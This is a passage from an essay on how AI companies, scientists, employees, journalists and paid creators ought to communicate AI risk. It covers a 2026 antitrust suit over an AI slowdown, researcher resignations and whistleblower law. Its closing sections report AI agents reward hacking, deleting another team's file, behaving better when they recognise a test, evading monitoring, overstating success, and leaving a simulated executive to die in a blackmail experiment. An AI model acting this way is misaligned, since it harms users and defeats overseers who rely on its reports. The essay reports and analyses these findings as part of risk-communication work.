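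In some respects the investors learned more than the public usually does. Anthropic told them that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that work. Models have become better at hiding their objectives, and the company's ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result". The company also warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident. That matters at least as much to victims as to shareholders, and a public warning about catastrophe could easily mention it.

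The filing also covers the break-ins. Mills reports that Anthropic told investors it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. In September it had told the public the same thing, but had added that the models had been reckless. Investors need both findings, because a model that does serious damage while sticking to its task can still cost the company a lot of money.

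Anthropic courts businesses by emphasising safety, as Ortutay notes, but it told investors that its models' capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. Both messages can be true, since a company can be more careful than its rivals while its safety measures still lag behind its models. But a hospital choosing an AI system needs that warning as much as a pension fund deciding whether to invest.

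The founders' letter in the prospectus is easier to criticise. They wrote that they started Anthropic largely to help the world gain AI's benefits and avoid its dangers, and Ortutay reports that the company presents the share sale as a step towards reducing the risks. The founders gain a great deal of money from the sale, whether or not it reduces those risks.

The filing also helps explain why slowing down is difficult. Anthropic has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing, and some of its contracts require minimum payments that it would still owe if slower progress reduced sales. Someone who reads only Amodei's essays could miss how expensive it might be for Anthropic to follow his advice.

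Anthropic therefore meets the standard in describing the danger itself but does less well on its likelihood and timing. This is only modest evidence that its public warnings are sincere, because once its leaders had made them, the lawyers could hardly have left them out.

### The lawsuit over slowing down

Executives who warn in public can also get into legal trouble. On 18 September 2026, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down. The case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, rests on Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which forbids competitors to agree to restrain trade (Levine, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*).

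These plaintiffs say the defendants made their deal in the open, whereas companies that fix prices usually do so in secret. Elon Musk posted "Dario is right" within about an hour of Amodei's September essay, and Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, expressed support the same day. The complaint also describes a working group of company representatives that had met regularly since July.

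The plaintiffs argue that subscribers pay for continuing improvements, so customers get less for their money if the companies improve their models more slowly and charge the same price. They concede that the slowdown hasn't yet affected any product. The first case conference is set for 23 December, according to Levine's account, updated in early October. No court has decided whether there was an agreement.

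The lawsuit is awkward for people who think the talk of slowing down is only marketing, because the plaintiffs can win damages only if the companies really did agree to hold back and harmed their customers by doing so. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, quotes the plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, saying that AI "will quickly spin out of human control and could kill us all" if private agreements between the companies govern its safety. Rowley apparently shares the defendants' fear but objects to the companies being in charge of AI safety.

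The plaintiffs say they don't mind companies asking Congress for regulation or for an exemption from antitrust law. Amodei had asked for a narrow waiver in his essay, while Altman thought the companies needn't wait for one. Senator Josh Hawley told a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption.

The suit could make executives more guarded, which would be bad for the public. But executives can still describe a danger, ask the government to act and announce what their own company will do regardless of its rivals. The legal risk comes mainly from agreeing with competitors on how fast to develop AI. Anthropic's later decision to wait 14 days before using a new model for research, regardless of what other companies did, is a safer promise and easier for outsiders to check.

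### Lawmakers' complaints about mixed messages

By October many politicians were tired of the warnings. Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, reported that lawmakers thought AI executives switched too often between promising prosperity and warning of doom, sometimes in a single appearance. Curi also reported that White House advisers and lawmakers saw the executives as a political liability. Senator John Curtis, a Republican, said they were "tripping over their own shoelaces" as they tried to sell AI to the public. Another Republican senator, Bernie Moreno, wrote to Amodei to complain about his "panic-inducing commentary". Ro Khanna, a Democratic member of the House, objected to Altman's suggestion that the world should accept some bad things in return for AI's benefits.

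Executives can consistently say that AI could bring prosperity or doom, just as a doctor can say that a drug could cure a patient or damage their liver. The patient would be worse off hearing only one of these possibilities, and executives have a duty to tell the public about both. But they could do more to explain how the two fit together. On 29 September OpenAI promoted more than 20 launches at its developers' conference in San Francisco, while its president was in Washington for meetings about AI. The company could have explained why it was still releasing other products after scrapping the update of its most powerful model. Without that explanation, people heard both that AI was too dangerous to rush and that a new always-on agent was coming.

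The complaints about conduct are harder to dismiss. Amodei attended a gathering with Trump in late September without mentioning that Anthropic's models had been involved in incidents affecting government websites. The company told officials about the incidents on 8 October and published a post the following evening, a Friday. "They were hiding the ball," one official told Curi. Anthropic replied that it had briefed the White House and the agencies once it had finished its reviews. The need to finish the reviews would justify a delay in explaining the incidents, but if the company already knew in September that they had happened, it could have said so then.

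Anthropic also confused people with a draft AI safety bill that would have overridden state AI laws, a step the company had broadly opposed. One of its policy officials later retreated from parts of the bill. Anthropic says it opposes overriding state laws unless there are rigorous federal rules. Critics attacked the bill for defining a catastrophe as an incident with 50 or more deaths, although California's law already uses a similar number.

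People familiar with meetings in Congress told Curi and Fried that legislators of both parties were increasingly frustrated with company officials, who seemed to welcome regulation in general but could be unhelpful about the details. Khanna said he had lost trust in OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in and after it withdrew from a hearing. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said the company had "engaged constructively and proactively" in dozens of meetings. A senior Democratic aide partly agreed, calling OpenAI frank and easy to reach, but said the industry was slow and indecisive about what it wanted.

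Curi concluded that the lesson for AI chief executives was to "do less". Saying less would help officials who would rather not regulate, but it would deprive the public of warnings from the people who know the most. The lawmakers would have a better case if they asked the executives to bring a draft law they were prepared to defend, and to report incidents before meeting the president.

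## What individuals owe the public

A person who knows something about AI risk may usually stay silent. Nobody blames a university chemist for having no published opinion on superintelligence, but a company that hides its test results withholds information that nobody else has. Individuals also have less information than organisations and little power to make a model safer. They have more to lose by speaking, because a company can survive bad publicity more easily than an employee can manage without a salary.

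The right to stay silent weakens when someone knows of a specific and serious danger, can report it without undue harm to themselves, and has reason to think nobody else will. An engineer who finds that a supposedly offline test machine is connected to the internet should tell someone who can disconnect it, such as a manager, but she doesn't need to tell the public. People who choose to speak in public also give up some of their right to silence. If the engineer praises her employer's safety tests in an interview and one of them failed, she should say so.

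### Scientists

In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. distinguished the "honest broker," who sets out the options and their likely consequences so that other people can choose, from the "issue advocate," who tries to persuade them to choose one option. For AI agents that can hack, an honest broker would describe the likely effects of keeping them offline, monitoring them, licensing them or leaving them alone, while an issue advocate would recommend one of these.

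Pielke thinks scientists can legitimately act as issue advocates, who argue for a policy, or as honest brokers, who lay out the options. He objects to "stealth issue advocacy", in which scientists claim only to report the science while using it to promote a policy. "The science says we must pause AI" is an example. Science can help estimate the danger, but the case for a pause also depends on how much people value the medicines and income it would delay. Pielke also thinks a committee can usually be a better honest broker than one person, because its members notice options that a single expert would overlook or dislike.

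In September 2026, the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio both explained AI risks and campaigned for action on them. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, a blog post of 11 September, he set out to explain the causes of the summer's incidents before deciding what to do about them. Twelve days later, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, he urged governments to act. In October he and Geoffrey Hinton joined about 400 other scientists in calling for measures including an international regulator (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*) and cutting models that can hack off from the internet by default (Kervin, 2026, *Scientists want tighter controls after AI containment failures*). He campaigns openly, but someone who reads only the blog post should know that its author is also campaigning.

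Many scientists avoid advocacy because they fear losing credibility. John Kotcher and colleagues tested this in *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* (2017). They showed 1,235 Americans a short biography of an invented climate scientist and one of six Facebook posts by him. In the post, he reported a finding, described the risks of climate change, discussed the pros and cons of several solutions, called for action in general, recommended limiting emissions from coal power plants, or recommended building more nuclear plants. Readers found him about equally credible in every case except the last, where they found him less credible. Recommending limits on coal emissions did not have this effect, so the particular policy seems to have mattered more than advocacy itself.

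The experiment tested only a single post by a stranger and couldn't show why nuclear power was different. Readers may have disliked the policy, or wondered why a climate scientist was recommending it. Party politics may damage credibility more. Floyd Zhang (2023) showed some Americans that the journal *Nature* had endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020. Trump supporters who saw the endorsement trusted the journal much less and were less likely to ask for its articles on vaccines, while Biden supporters hardly changed their opinion. Neither experiment concerned AI, but together they suggest that scientists can ask for a specific safety rule at a modest risk to their credibility, and that endorsing a candidate is riskier.

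Scientists who speak about AI should disclose any company money, shares or privileged access to models. They should also present the best evidence against their own view and say where their expertise ends. Someone who trains neural networks may know a great deal about how models learn but no more than a well-read amateur about how China would respond to a treaty. Saying "I study how models learn, but I'm relying on other people about China" is enough. Scientists who are only informing the public don't owe it a remedy, but those who are advocating should say exactly what they want done and who should do it.

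### Company employees

Employees are in a harder position, because the facts that matter most are often confidential. The 2018 code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body for computer scientists, obliges members to report signs that a system might cause harm. If their leaders do nothing, it may be necessary to "blow the whistle", but members should first assess the situation carefully, because "capricious or misguided reporting" can itself do harm. Under the code, members should keep confidences unless the information is evidence that someone has broken the law, the organisation's rules or the code. They should also work only in areas where they are competent, disclose conflicts of interest, and speak for their employer only with permission. The code has no legal force, and many AI researchers don't belong to the association.

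#### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon was 27 and worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from a huge amount of text. Common Dreams' *Anthropic Researcher Quits, Citing Internal Fears That AI 'Could Kill Us All'* reproduces the thread in which he resigned. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly, and that AI's developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He said that senior people admitted to more fear in private than they did to the press. He thought many staff at OpenAI hadn't absorbed what was at stake, while those at Anthropic had but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first.

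Coxon's evidence was three years of working at the two companies and talking to colleagues. He published no documents and described no incident except the attack on Hugging Face, which was already public. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complains that he gave the public no proof and nothing to do. She quotes Ian Krietzberg, a journalist at Puck, who objected that Coxon wasn't "blowing the whistle" on either company because he revealed nothing new about its practices.

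That criticism is partly right about disclosure. What insiders say in private about the danger is material information, and Coxon was in a position to hear it. Colleagues, including Hubinger, also supported him by name. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Joe Benton, another Anthropic safety researcher, called his account "broadly accurate". This is good evidence about opinion at Anthropic, but not at OpenAI.

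Coxon was also fairly open about his financial interests. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested, and that he still held shares in OpenAI. Forlini thought giving up the Anthropic shares protected him from accusations of profiting, but she didn't mention his OpenAI shares. Those are hardly a reason to doubt him, since a pause in AI development would probably lower their value.

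The post's main fault is that it sounds like an accusation of misconduct. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but was worried about what competition would make it do later. He told *The Wall Street Journal* that he thought the company's safety efforts were earnest, but that no company could responsibly build AI that outperforms people at a wide range of tasks without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. "Neither company is acting responsibly" is a fair summary of that opinion, but someone who read only the post could easily think he had watched Anthropic cut corners. He could have prevented that misunderstanding by adding, "I haven't seen Anthropic skip safety work. I think the race itself is irresponsible."

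The post does less well on proportion. Coxon gave a date for extinction but no probability, and he attributed the belief to "the people building AI", as if they all shared it. He also predicted, without conditions, that there will "soon be superhuman systems that can hack anything" and "revolutionize any field overnight". He had watched models improve quickly, which is good evidence that they will become much better at hacking, but not that they will be able to hack anything. But he didn't present disaster as inevitable, and he described himself as optimistic about the potential for coordination.

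Coxon offered more of a remedy than his critics acknowledged. CTech's *Gambling with our lives* reports that he thought the Hugging Face attack had made agreements between American companies on pacing more realistic, and that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. He also asked other researchers to demand different conditions from their employers. Forlini is right that Coxon gave ordinary readers no instructions. But under the remedy norm, a speaker should name someone who can act, and AI companies and their researchers can do more about this danger than most of Coxon's readers can.

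Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, asked why so many people had accepted a junior researcher's word, and thought the press had assumed that people who make a technology know best. It's a useful question. Training models qualifies Coxon to say how fast they are improving and what his colleagues believe, but it doesn't make him an authority on whether a superintelligence could kill everyone, which nobody has settled. Ball goes too far in calling Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, a mere foot soldier. A junior employee can also accurately report what senior people say.

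#### David Robinson's departure from OpenAI

Robinson's warning was narrower and easier to check. He had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He explained his resignation in *The Atlantic* on 3 October. He argued that OpenAI releases products, looks for problems and then improves its safeguards, and that this method guarantees occasional failures, which grow as the models become more capable. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, quotes him describing his former colleagues as smart and hard-working but too rushed to take enough care.

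Robinson wanted AI companies to operate like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection, so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as writing that in three and a half years he had never met a colleague with experience of keeping aircraft or reactors safe. Coxon's critics had asked for this kind of detail. It reveals no secrets, comes from Robinson's own experience, and OpenAI could answer it by naming such a colleague or hiring one. The company's published reply instead listed improvements to its security, training and monitoring, and said that it pauses training when it needs to slow down.

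One weakness of the comparison with nuclear power is that engineers understand how a reactor can fail and can design each layer of protection accordingly, whereas researchers still can't fully explain why models misbehave. Extra layers would help with mistakes such as connecting a test machine to the internet, but less with a model that finds a way around all of them. Robinson allowed for this by also calling for new science and admitting that the industry's ways of measuring a model's values are crude.

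He disclosed that he had hired a public relations firm and said the decision to speak was his alone. Readers may reasonably want to know who is paying the firm, but disclosing the hire was still better than letting them find out later.

#### Bengio's call to leave

Five days after Robinson's essay appeared, Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), a letter to researchers he had trained and those who had trained on his work. He confessed he had played down the danger for years because he wanted to continue the research he loved. The confession makes the letter more persuasive because he accuses his readers only of a mistake he made himself.

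People who leave can speak more freely, and a company that loses its best safety researchers may have to explain why. But those who leave lose access to unreleased models, and someone less careful may replace them. Whether leaving does more good than staying depends on what the researcher was achieving. Robinson wondered whether he should have stayed to fight for change, but said he and his colleagues were so busy that they seldom had time even to consider it. Someone in that position gives up little by leaving. Hubinger, by contrast, could say publicly that his employer lacked a plan for aligning superintelligence, and readers took notice partly because he still worked there.

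Staff can also object together without resigning. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the US government to support tools for pacing AI development, according to Lichtenberg. Nobody has shown whether letters like this achieve more than resignations. Bengio's advice should therefore come with a condition, such as that the employee has asked for a specific change and the company has refused it. His readers should also know that he founded LawZero, a non-profit that researches safer AI and could hire some of the people who leave.

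#### Marking a personal estimate

Employees who give a probability should make clear that it is their own, as Hubinger did with "I personally think". He also cited Anthropic's risk report for current models, so readers could tell his opinion from the company's published position. A fuller version would be: "This is my own estimate. Anthropic hasn't adopted it, I can't derive it from data, and some of my colleagues would give a much lower number."

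A statement made in a personal capacity can still contain factual claims. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's research on overseeing AI, also supported Coxon, and did so in a personal capacity, according to City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’*. But he was describing what AI developers in general believe, and added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", as VandeHei and Allen reported. Anthropic could check this factual claim with an anonymous survey of its staff, and until someone does, Marks should say how many people he has in mind.

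A former job title can also make a number seem more authoritative than it is. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute, wrote in *Time* that the chance of human extinction from AI smarter than people was about 50%. The News International reported this and said Coxon had resigned with a similar prediction, although Coxon's post gave no percentage. Speakers can't prevent every reporting error like this, but Irving's readers should at least know whether the figure came from his work at the institute or from his own reasoning.

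### Agreements that silence staff, and laws that protect them

Until 2024, employees leaving OpenAI risked a great deal of money if they criticised it. In May that year the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that the company asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to disparage it or reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares, and that he hadn't known about the clause and was embarrassed by it. *Vox* then published company documents that gave OpenAI this power and had his signature on them. OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees from the agreement.

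A non-disparagement clause damages the public record even if the company never enforces it. If ten former employees praise a company and none criticise it, readers can't tell whether those who said nothing are satisfied or afraid. Former staff who write about an old employer should therefore disclose any such clause, if they legally can.

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former AI company employees published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The Verge's *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough* describes all 13 as former OpenAI employees, but four still worked there and two came from Google DeepMind. They asked companies for four commitments:

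- not to forbid or punish criticism about risks;
- to let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent body;
- to allow staff to discuss risks openly, provided they protect trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other methods have failed.

The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report crimes, whereas many of AI's dangers aren't illegal. The last commitment, which concerns publication, is the most contentious, because a company can't easily check whether an angry employee has understood the danger, and leaked details could help an attacker or a rival. The letter tried to deal with this by making publication a last resort.

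California's SB 53 gives employees part of what the letter asked for. Since January 2026, it has barred developers of the most powerful models from silencing or punishing certain staff who reasonably believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law's other rules. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on what they are doing about the report.

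The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so a pretraining researcher like Coxon may fall outside it. It also protects only reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities and people inside the company with the power to investigate or fix the problem, not social media posts or magazine essays. Other workers in California can rely on an older law that protects reports of illegal conduct, but Coxon didn't allege any.

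European law is broader in one respect. Since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act. It can protect someone who goes public if the authorities failed to act on an earlier report, or if the danger to the public is imminent. But the person must suspect a breach of the law, and sincere alarm about where the industry is heading isn't enough.

Employees with evidence of a specific danger should get independent legal advice before publishing anything, and keep a record of whom they told and when. Bot Mutiny mentions reports that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Outsiders can't tell from these reports whether the company punished them for raising a concern or for being careless with secrets. A dated report to a regulator would make it easier to tell.

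Employees owe the public suggestions for fixing a problem only as far as their knowledge allows. Robinson had spent years writing safety reports, so could suggest how to run a company more carefully. A junior engineer who finds a dangerous fault has done enough by reporting it to someone who can investigate.

### Journalists

The Society of Professional Journalists, an American association, asks its members to seek the truth, minimise harm, act independently, and be accountable and transparent. Under its code, they should provide context, take special care not to oversimplify when promoting or summarising a story, label advocacy and commentary, disclose conflicts they can't avoid, and correct mistakes promptly and prominently. The code is voluntary, and the society states that it isn't legally enforceable.

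Journalists rarely have first-hand knowledge of AI risk, so they show the limits of their expertise mostly by attributing claims accurately, which is harder than it looks. Huamani (2026), in *Gambling with our lives*, wrote that Coxon had warned that "some" people working on AI believed it could threaten human life by the end of the decade. Coxon's own words were "the people building AI" and "kill us all". Huamani's version is probably closer to the truth about the industry, but it reports Coxon's claim less accurately, so readers could not see that Coxon had overgeneralised. A reporter can quote the original and then add that researchers disagree.

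The same report says that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Other outlets counted more than 100 million views, and one person can view a post several times.

Reporters should also ask what an estimate is based on. Ball describes an interview on the BBC's *Newsnight* in which Hinton called Hubinger's figure of 10% "not unreasonable" and Victoria Derbyshire answered, "Wow. Oh my god." Many viewers probably felt the same, but she could have helped them more by asking how anyone arrives at that figure and which scientists think it is far too high.

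Reassuring claims about AI risk need sources too. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* states that most AI experts see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to humanity, but cites no survey. The AI Impacts surveys can't confirm or refute this because they don't cover imminent danger, but they show that many researchers take the possibility of extinction seriously. The article is more careful about a possible conflict of interest, disclosing that *The Washington Post* has a content partnership with OpenAI.

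Journalists should report what remedy a speaker proposes, or that the speaker proposes none, but they don't have to invent one themselves. Forlini's complaint would have been stronger if she had mentioned the temporary ban.

### Paid creators

Campaign groups have begun to pay online creators because the groups' own videos attract few viewers. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that ControlAI, a British non-profit, got just over 8,000 views in total on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration got 1.6 million. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects through a programme that planned to spend $100,000 a month. Another scheme, the Frame Fellowship, supported creators for eight weeks and required 60% of their output in that time to be about AI's effects on society.

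People who want lighter regulation pay creators as well. *WIRED* reported in 2026 that Build American AI, a non-profit linked to a political fund backed by executives from OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, was paying influencers to promote American AI and portray Chinese AI as a threat. The duty to viewers is the same in both cases, even if only one of the messages is true.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission's guides on endorsements tell creators to disclose payment clearly, in the video itself as well as in the description. The guides deal with advertising for products and services, so they may not cover a video sponsored by a group that sells nothing, but creators should disclose the payment anyway. They should also say what the sponsor wants, not just "ad", because viewers know what a shampoo company wants but may not know whether the sponsor of a video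 about AI wants a ban or fewer rules. One sentence could cover this: "ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, paid for this video, and I had the final say over the script." If the sponsor approved the script, the creator should say so. Creators should also mention any fellowship or training course that influenced their choice of subject.

Viewers assume that a presenter believes the message. Hank Green's science channel SciShow made an episode sponsored by ControlAI that got 1.8 million views. Green told the newspaper that he leans towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us", though he takes other views seriously and had interviewed people on several sides. He can present an argument he doubts, as teachers often do, but a viewer who trusts his judgement would want to hear that doubt in the episode.

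Creators without a sponsor still earn money from attention. Drew Spartz's video about Anthropic's blackmail experiment did badly until he replaced "blackmail" with "murder" in the title, after which it reached 10 million views. He had some basis for the change, because in a more contrived version of the experiment, many models cancelled an emergency alert and left a trapped executive to die. But the executive was fictional, and a title containing "murder" should make clear that the scenario was simulated.

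A creator who isn't a specialist can show the limits of their expertise by putting the source on screen and saying who checked the script. Creators don't owe viewers a remedy, but if they offer one, they should be honest about how much it can do. One ControlAI collaboration was titled "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You", but an action that takes one viewer 17 seconds could at most slightly improve the chances of a law or a treaty.

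### Whether individuals may be blunter

It seems reasonable to let a person speak more bluntly than an institution. A government's statement can move markets and change what the police do, and a company's can bind it in court, whereas a researcher who writes "I think this could kill us" speaks only for themselves. Strict rules would also silence the people with the least time and legal help. Despite her criticism, Forlini thought Coxon's lack of detail might make it easier for other insiders to speak, because they wouldn't feel they had to prove everything.

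The reply is that one person can mislead an audience as badly as a company can, so the duty should depend on reach. By the time Forlini wrote, Coxon's post had more than 150 million views, far more than most corporate announcements get. If one reader in 20 mistook such a post for a report of misconduct, a post with 1,000 readers would mislead 50 people, and one with 100 million would mislead 5 million.

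But speakers often can't predict their reach. Lichtenberg compares Coxon's post with two similar resignation posts. Jan Leike's, on leaving OpenAI in 2024, got 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's, on leaving Anthropic in February 2026, got about 1 million. He suggests that the public was more willing to listen by September, partly because of anger about data centres, and that people may also have believed the warning because they kept seeing it. False claims can spread this way as easily as true ones, so the size of Coxon's audience isn't evidence that he was right. It would also be unfair to call the same words responsible at 1 million views and irresponsible at 100 million if the speaker couldn't have foreseen the difference.

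Wide reach is a reason to check a warning more carefully, which someone with millions of followers can plan for and someone with 200 usually can't. It isn't a reason to soften the warning, because reach also multiplies the good that an accurate one does. A private person may say bluntly what they believe and fear, but anyone who accuses a named company of acting irresponsibly needs evidence. If a post spreads unexpectedly, its author should correct any misunderstanding in the same thread, where later readers will see it. Coxon said that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety, but he said it in an interview that many readers of his post will never have seen.

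## Checking a message before and after it is published

Writers are poor judges of their own warnings because they already know what they meant. Someone who had no part in writing the message should review it. The reviewer needs the writer's notes and sources as well as the text, because facts the writer left out are hard to spot from the text alone. It helps if the reviewer writes down what the headline seems to mean before reading the article.

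| Question | The message passes if | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Does it include the material facts? | The notes contain nothing that would change a reasonable reader's mind and that the text omits without explanation | The worst result, or the speaker's stake, appears only in the notes |
| Can readers tell what each estimate means? | They can find the event, period, conditions, owner and basis | "Experts say", or a percentage of nothing in particular |
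| Does the wording fit the evidence? | The reviewer finds none of the four signs of catastrophising, and none of their reassuring equivalents | "Will" where the source has "could", or "safe" where it has "safe if" |
| Does it offer a remedy? | It names who can act and roughly how much that would help, or admits that nobody knows a remedy | "More must be done" |
| Is the headline true by itself? | Someone who reads nothing else gets the right idea of what happened, and where | A condition that appears only in the article |

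The reviewer should be able to point to the words that justify each pass. If the message fails any check, the reviewer should send it back, because a good remedy doesn't make up for a false number.

### Gray Swan's cheating tests

A writer could easily use some results published in December 2026 to reassure people or to frighten them, which makes the results a good exercise. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI security company Gray Swan, includes a test of how often AI agents cheat, which researchers call reward hacking. Averaged over 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, or one in 125. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the two highest rates as 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

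Before drafting, the writer should find out how Gray Swan chose the 25 scenarios. Its researchers write their own tests to measure hazards, so the scenarios are not a random sample of the work people give to agents. The researchers keep the contents private so that the tests don't end up in models' training data. They don't explain on the tracker's front page why they chose these 25, so a writer who can't find the reason in the published methodology should ask them.

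The writer also needs to know what counted as cheating. According to Faisal, it included tampering with the scoring system, reaching a goal in a way that undermined it, and crossing a boundary. One agent, asked to free up space in shared file storage, deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. Many readers would call that reckless rather than dishonest, so a message that uses the word "cheat" has to define it.

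Gray Swan repeated each variant of a scenario only five times, so the rates are imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a margin of error from 1.2% to 7.8%. Ranking models a few points apart would be unwise, but chance can't explain the gap between 0.8% and 62.8%.

Finally, Gray Swan has possible conflicts of interest. It says it pays for its public tests itself and has a written policy on such conflicts, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers, which it advertises in *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*. Zico Kolter, one of its founders, joined OpenAI's board in 2024, and OpenAI's models took the top four places in the cheating test. This doesn't show that Gray Swan favoured them, but a reader comparing OpenAI with Google would want to know about this connection.

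### Three drafts

In these invented drafts, bold type marks the words that make the difference. The first hides the problem:

> Headline: AI agents **pass** independent safety test
>
> New tests bring good news for business. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra finished **more than 99%** of its runs without cheating, and **leading models** from Anthropic also did well. Companies can **now trust agents with everyday work**.

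The figure is correct, but the draft still fails. "Leading models" lets the writer leave out every model that did badly, and Gray Swan set no pass mark. The draft's last sentence turns a low score on one test into a general assurance. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) is a reason for caution, because it found that an earlier Astra model attempted unauthorised attacks more often than two older OpenAI models did.

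The second draft catastrophises:

> Headline: AI cheats on **up to 63% of jobs**
>
> AI agents **will** lie and break rules to get what they want, new tests show. If they cheat on small tasks today, **they will turn on us tomorrow**, and **nobody can stop them**.

"Up to" presents the worst of 20 models as if it were typical, and "jobs" makes test scenarios sound like ordinary work. The prediction has a little support, since Faisal mentions research in which models that learned to cheat in training later misbehaved more seriously. That research is a reason to worry about cheating, but it doesn't show that the agents in these tests will turn on anyone. "Nobody can stop them" is hard to reconcile with a model that cheated in one run in 125.

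A draft that meets all three norms takes more words:

> Headline: **Some** AI agents often cheat **in safety tests**, while others rarely do
>
> The security company Gray Swan ran 20 AI models through 25 scenarios **written by its own researchers**. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in **0.8%** of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in **62.8%**. Cheating meant taking an improper shortcut, such as deleting another team's file to free up space. The tests **don't measure how often agents cheat in ordinary work**. Companies can limit what their agents may delete and check records of what the agents did, which should catch **some of the cheating**. Gray Swan **sells tests to AI developers**, and one of its founders **joined OpenAI's board in 2024**.

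For a social media post, the writer could shorten this to: "In 25 test scenarios, AI agents cheated in 0.8% to 62.8% of runs, depending on the model. Rates in ordinary work may be very different." The short version leaves out the remedy and Gray Swan's interests, so it should link to the full version.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also states the limits of its test near the top. It reports in its opening paragraph that the model broke into a simulated company network in all 12 attempts, and immediately adds that the testers had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was watching, and a set-up error had given the model a head start.

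Some evidence supports the remedy in the third draft. In the 44 cases collected in METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from the logs, so routine monitoring could have caught them all. But the collection can't include incidents that nobody noticed, which is why the promise in the draft is to catch only some of the cheating.

Simply telling agents not to cheat may not work. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), published by MIRI, a non-profit that campaigns against building superintelligence, reports that on one task a model cheated 80% of the time with the original instructions and 95% of the time when asked to use only the methods the task's designer probably intended.

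### Why a test rate isn't a rate in ordinary use

Gray Swan's figure is an average over its 25 scenarios. A rate in ordinary use would be an average over everything people ask agents to do, with common jobs counting for more than rare ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent cheats in 60% of jobs that offer an easy way to cheat and in 1% of the rest. If one job in 50 offers an easy way, the rate in ordinary use is

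0.02 × 0.60 + 0.98 × 0.01 ≈ 0.022, or about 2.2%.

A test in which every job had an easy way to cheat would give a cheating rate of 60% for the same agent. A test can also understate cheating, because a model may behave better when it recognises a test, and real jobs may offer ways to cheat that nobody thought to include.

Small changes in a scenario can change the result completely. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) repeated an experiment in which a version of Astra was told it was being tested on its ability to play chess. The model secretly used a chess program in all 20 runs. After Hoang added a definition of "your own ability" as what the model could work out for itself, the model used the program in none of five runs. The first result alone would support the headline "AI cheats at chess every time", although the model may partly have misunderstood the rules.

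Researchers have begun to measure directly how agents behave in ordinary use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real sessions in which agents wrote software. About 2% of the sessions contained severe cases of evading monitoring, and about 2% contained severe cases of overstating success. A writer shouldn't present either these figures or Gray Swan's 62.8% as correcting the other, because the two studies counted different behaviour. Zhang's sessions also aren't a random sample of all use, because they came from a public dataset and the researchers' own organisation.

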